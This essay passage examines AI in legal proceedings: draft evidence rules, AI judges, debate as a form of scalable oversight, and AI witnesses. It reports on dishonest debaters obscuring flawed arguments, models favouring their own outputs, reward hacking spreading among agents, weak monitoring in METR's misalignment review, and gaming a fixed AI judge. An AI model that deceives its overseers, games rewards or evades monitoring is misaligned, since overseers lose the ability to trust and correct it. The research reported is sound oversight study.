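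The committee rewrote the rule in May 2026, and its chair explains the changes in Furman (2026), *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*. The new draft covers only AI and would normally require an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the evidence. In exceptional cases, a judge could accept other proof, such as convincing tests. In June the committee that oversees the drafters took no action on the rule and left it for further study.

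The drafters of the proposed rule on AI evidence scheduled a conference with technical experts for October 15, 2026. Beforehand, LCJ, a coalition of companies and defense lawyers, asked in *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration* whether anyone could properly test AI evidence at trial without an expert to cross-examine. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the project. Even if the rule survives, it cannot take effect before December 2029, according to *On the Potential Abrogation of Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9)*. Ontario may move faster. In *Ontario to formalize civil procedure rules on AI-generated evidence*, Wilbur (2026) expected the text of the province's draft rules in November.

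Under the draft's explanatory note, a judge should usually exclude an AI system's result if no one can explain how the system reached it. The party offering the result can overcome this by showing how developers trained the system and that studies found a low error rate. The committee's papers quote the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, who ask whether you would rather trust an aircraft that has never flown but comes with a detailed explanation of why it is safe, or one that has made 100 safe flights but comes with no explanation.

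Most people would probably choose the second aircraft, but its 100 safe flights show only, with 95 percent confidence, that it crashes on fewer than about 3 percent of flights. Testing also requires known answers. A hospital can check an AI system's diagnoses against later biopsies, but nobody has a comparable way to check whether an unusual engineering decision was careless.

Solum (2026) reports in *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* that Jeffrey Bellin, a law professor at Vanderbilt, would instead use the hearsay rule, which generally stops witnesses from repeating what another person told them. No current rule squarely prevents a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT concluded the defendant was guilty, so Bellin would treat an AI system's statements like a person's. The committee doubts that hearsay law fits, because the remedy for hearsay is to cross-examine the speaker, and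 nobody can cross-examine an AI process. That objection is weaker now that AI agents can answer questions, although their answers may not reflect how they reached a conclusion.

### AI systems as judges

Two experiments suggest that AI systems follow clear law more strictly than human judges do. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) gave OpenAI's GPT-4o a simulated war crimes appeal that 31 US federal judges had decided in an earlier experiment. The researchers varied how sympathetic the defendant seemed and whether the lower court's decision agreed with precedent. Precedent strongly affected GPT-4o's decisions, and sympathy did not. The human judges showed the opposite pattern, while law students behaved like GPT-4o. Posner and Saran tried several prompts to make the model act more like a judge, but none worked.

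In *Silicon Formalism* (2026), Posner and Saran tested newer models on a dispute about which state's law governs a car accident. The accident happened in Kansas or Nebraska, and the suit was filed in Wyoming or South Dakota. One of the two states where the suit could be filed applies a fixed rule, and the other applies a more flexible standard. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro gave the legally correct answer every time. According to the website Conflict of Laws, federal judges deciding the same kind of case were less predictable than the researchers expected, even when they applied a seemingly clear rule.

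Posner and Saran counted any departure from the law as an error, although a flexible standard may allow a judge to reach an unexpected result. Both experiments also gave the judge the facts and the relevant law. A suit over expert work is usually harder because the parties disagree about what happened and the law requires only "reasonable" care. *The Silicon Reasonable Person* (Arbel, 2025) explores whether AI can predict how ordinary people judge reasonableness. A system that predicted those judgments perfectly would presumably also reproduce jurors' hindsight bias.

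AI judges look less consistent when the meaning of the law is open to interpretation. In *Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models Are Unreliable Judges* (2025), Choi found that models' interpretations of legal language depended heavily on the wording of the prompt and the choice of model. *Generative Misinterpretation* (Grimmelmann and colleagues, 2026) calls the results reported by supporters of AI interpretation brittle and often arbitrary. Newer models may be more consistent, and a court could commit to one model and prompt before any dispute arises.

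Keeping the model fixed creates another problem, because a litigant with access to it can test briefs on it before filing, which no lawyer can do with a human judge. Suppose each new version of a brief has a 1 percent chance of changing the AI judge's decision for some irrelevant reason. An agent that tries 500 versions has more than a 99 percent chance of finding one that does.

Surveys suggest that most federal judges already use AI in some capacity, according to the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?* One appeals judge asked an AI model whether installing an in-ground trampoline counted as "landscaping" under an insurance policy, though the answer did not decide the case.

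AI may start deciding whole cases in private arbitration, where the parties agree in advance to accept the result. The American Arbitration Association has built an AI platform that is meant to produce faster and much cheaper decisions. Feiner's *All rise for JudgeGPT* profiles Bridget McCormack, a former chief justice of Michigan who is developing an AI decision-maker. She expects it to make mistakes, as judges do, but to have enough time for all its cases.

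Posner doubts that AI will replace judges, partly because a model's legal arguments may not be what led it to its decision. He would rather have a human decide a close case, even by coin flip, "so we can argue about it".

### AI debate as a formal trial

In a trial, each side has a reason to expose flaws in the other's case. *AI Safety via Debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) builds on this idea. It proposes that two AI systems take turns making short statements, and a human judge then decides which gave the more truthful and useful information. Each system is rewarded only for winning, so it benefits from pointing out the other's falsehoods.

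The paper's main result concerns a polynomial-time judge, whose work grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size, such as its square or cube. With one adviser, this judge can settle questions in NP, the class where a correct "yes" comes with a proof that is quick to check. With two debaters who play perfectly, the judge can settle questions in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, even if it needs an enormous amount of time. Computer scientists generally believe that PSPACE is much larger than NP.

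A board game shows where debate gets its extra power. Suppose the question is whether White can force a win, and each player makes 20 moves with two options each time. A complete winning plan for White must cover 2²⁰, or about a million, sequences of replies. In a debate, one system plays White, the other plays Black, and the judge watches a single game of 40 moves. If White can force a win, a perfect player will win that game as White.

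Similarly, one debater can attack a step of an argument, and the other can defend it with smaller steps. They continue until the remaining disagreement is simple enough for the judge to resolve without checking the rest of the argument.

The result assumes that both debaters play perfectly, that the judge makes no mistake about the last step, and that the question can be broken down in this way. Courts cannot count on any of these. Doctors, for example, seem to win some malpractice trials because they have better experts and lawyers, and the gap between two litigants with unequal AI systems could be much larger.

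Barnes and Christiano described another weakness in 2020, after experiments with human debaters, which researchers call the obfuscated-argument problem. A dishonest debater can present an argument of 1,000 steps, one of which is wrong, without knowing which one. The honest debater may know that the conclusion is false but be unable to find the bad step, and a random guess would find it one time in 1,000. The judge cannot simply side with the doubter, because anyone could raise the same doubt about a sound argument of the same length.

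Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras proposed a partial solution in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025). One debater, the prover, breaks its claim into smaller ones, and the other, the estimator, gives each a probability instead of having to name the false one. The prover then disputes one of the estimates, and the debate continues on that claim.

Suppose the estimator gives each of the 1,000 steps a 99.9 percent chance of being correct. If the steps are independent, the chance that they are all correct is only about 37 percent, so the argument fails even though nobody has found the error. The honest debater needs about as much computing power as its opponent. But the method works only for arguments whose conclusions still hold when the estimates change slightly, so a true conclusion that depends on 1,000 fragile steps could also fail.

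### Experiments with weaker judges

Early experiments were encouraging when the judge lacked information. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Khan and colleagues had AI systems debate questions about stories that the judges had not read. Human judges were right 88 percent of the time after a debate, compared with 60 percent without one. For AI judges, the figures were 76 and 48 percent. Judges also became more accurate when the researchers made the debaters more persuasive.

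A judge who has not read a story can still understand a passage that a debater quotes from it. A gap in expertise is harder to close, because quoting evidence does not help a judge who cannot evaluate it. Kenton and colleagues (2024) tested both situations in *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs*. Debate helped AI judges who were missing a text, but results were mixed on tasks such as mathematics and coding, where the judge had the same information as the debaters but was less able. Across all tasks, debate beat a single adviser who argued for a randomly chosen answer.

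*Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight* (Engels et al., 2025) measured how well weaker AI systems oversee stronger ones in several games, using ratings like those of chess players. When the stronger system was rated 400 points higher, the overseer succeeded in 51.7 percent of debates but in only about 10 percent of games that required it to detect a hidden flaw in computer code. A chess player rated 400 points below an opponent is expected to score about 9 percent. Debate therefore seems to reduce the stronger side's advantage considerably, but success rates fell further as the gap grew.

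The models in all three papers are now old. Stronger models would make better debaters and better judges, so the results for a given gap in ability between the two probably matter more than any one model's accuracy. None of the experiments involved deciding whether someone had taken reasonable care.

### When checking is easier than producing

Mathematics is the field where a judge who knows less than the experts can most easily check their claims. According to Anthropic's *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (2026), dozens of AI agents working under one researcher wrote a complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. Instead of choosing between two groups of experts, the twelve non-mathematicians in Brewer's example could run the proof through a simple checking program, though someone would still have to confirm that the statement the program checked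 was Fermat's theorem.

A few legal questions are similar, but the central ones in a negligence or loyalty case usually are not.

| Claim in court | How a less capable court could check it |
| --- | --- |
| The conclusion follows from the stated assumptions | Run a proof checker |
| An error on a web page caused the agent's order | Correct the page and rerun the agent |
| A cheaper design would also have been safer | Build or simulate both designs |
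| The agent took reasonable care | No direct check, because the court must decide what the agent should have foreseen |
| The agent acted for its principal's benefit | No direct check, because the same act can have different motives |
| The risk was worth taking | No direct check, because one outcome reveals little about the odds |

Even without a direct check, an AI critic could help find flaws that are hard to spot but obvious once someone points them out. It could search a million-page record for omissions like the missing discussion of airbags in *State Farm*, and poorer litigants might be able to afford it. If the court had made the Post Office hand over Fujitsu's error log, an AI system could have read it for Seema Misra in minutes.

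The critic would help much less if the dispute depended on judgment. Suppose one AI system testifies that a 2 percent risk of a reactor fault was acceptable, and another testifies that the risk was 6 percent. If the difference depends on physics that no human in the courtroom understands, the judge has the same problem as with two human experts who disagree.

### Whether an AI witness would be independent

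An AI witness might avoid the partisanship of hired human experts because it earns no fees from the side that calls it. But a party can question ten models and call the most favorable one, or train a model to favor its case. A court could appoint its own system, and Stanford Law School's *Legal AI's Legibility Problem* reports a proposal for neutral public bodies, possibly including the US standards agency, to test legal AI systems. That would help with partisanship, but the court's system could still make the same mistakes as the agent it was judging.

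AI models often agree when they are wrong, as the medical section described. Suppose two AI witnesses each answer 10 percent of yes-or-no questions wrongly. If their errors are independent, an answer they agree on is wrong only 1.2 percent of the time. If the second witness makes half of the first one's mistakes, the figure rises to 5.6 percent. A court that assumed the errors were independent would be badly overconfident in the answers the witnesses agreed on.

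Models may also favor their own work. In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (2024), Panickssery, Bowman and Feng found that models better at recognizing their own writing showed a stronger preference for it. The models they tested are old, but a court would still be wise not to appoint a witness built on the same model as the defendant's agent. Using another developer's model would not remove errors that the two models share.

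An AI investigator might even learn to cheat from the agents it examines. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with six leading models and about 20,000 agents. Of the agents that rarely cheated alone, 94 percent cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. Rejecting the teammate's cheat did little to prevent this. In networks of 256 agents, 44 percent of those with a cheating neighbor cheated, compared with 2 percent of the others.

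Those agents were teammates, not investigators, so reading a defendant's logs may not have the same effect. But the result is a good reason to keep a court's AI system separate from the agents it investigates, and to test it on logs that contain known cheating.

AI systems also seem weak at judging plans to make AI safe, which a court might need to assess in a suit against a developer. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models could choose the better of two safety research proposals. Across 92 pairs, the best model agreed with experts' labels 60 percent of the time, compared with an estimated 77 percent for humans. Random guessing would usually score between about 40 and 60 percent on that many pairs, so even the best model may have done no better than chance. When Sarah Wang repeated the test with three newer models in November 2026, two scored near chance and one scored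 below it.

These results may not apply to every kind of expert judgment, and the experts' labels could be wrong. But they show that a model can be excellent at mathematics and still be a poor judge of which safety plan is better. A court would have to test its AI witness on questions like the one in dispute.

METR, the evaluation group that tested models' written reasoning, has shown what skilled outsiders can do with limited information. In October 2026 it reviewed Anthropic's claim that, as of July, its models posed a low risk of causing catastrophic harm by pursuing aims the company did not intend (misalignment). METR's best guess was that the claim was right, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to do such harm. It called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that the company's methods would detect a higher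 risk.

After seeing some examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, METR thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. This supports giving courts their usual power to demand documents, because outsiders who see only what a company publishes may get too favorable a picture. But if more capable models undermined METR's main reason for agreeing with Anthropic, more documents would not restore it.

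### Agents that use and make the law

In *Superintelligence and Law*, Kolt expects AI agents to use the law as well as be subject to it. An agent that buys market data and never receives it might sue for a refund, and another might negotiate a license to use someone's invention. AI systems already draft legislation, interpret contracts and write opinions like those of judges, so agents can also produce law and could help shape the rules that govern them.

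Kolt thinks that legal doctrine could become more centralized and brittle, and easier for AI agents to manipulate. He also thinks that agents with superhuman abilities to gather information and enforce rules could strengthen legal institutions as well as undermine them. Kolt and others propose designing AI systems to follow the law and to respect the values that keep legal institutions legitimate. He acknowledges that this will be difficult for superintelligent agents, since lawmakers wrote existing law without them in mind.

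An AI agent could influence the law without drafting any of it or breaking any rule. Courts in the US and England follow precedent, and settlements don't create it. Suppose a company faces 1,000 similar suits over its AI agent, and victims would win 700 of them at trial. If the company's lawyers could predict each result perfectly, they could settle those 700 and fight the other 300. Every judgment would then favor the company, even though victims would have won most of the suits at trial.

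Companies already choose which cases to settle by predicting how courts will rule, but their predictions are far from perfect. Better AI predictions would make published decisions less representative of disputes as a whole, and a court's own AI system would rely on those decisions when advising the judge in later cases.
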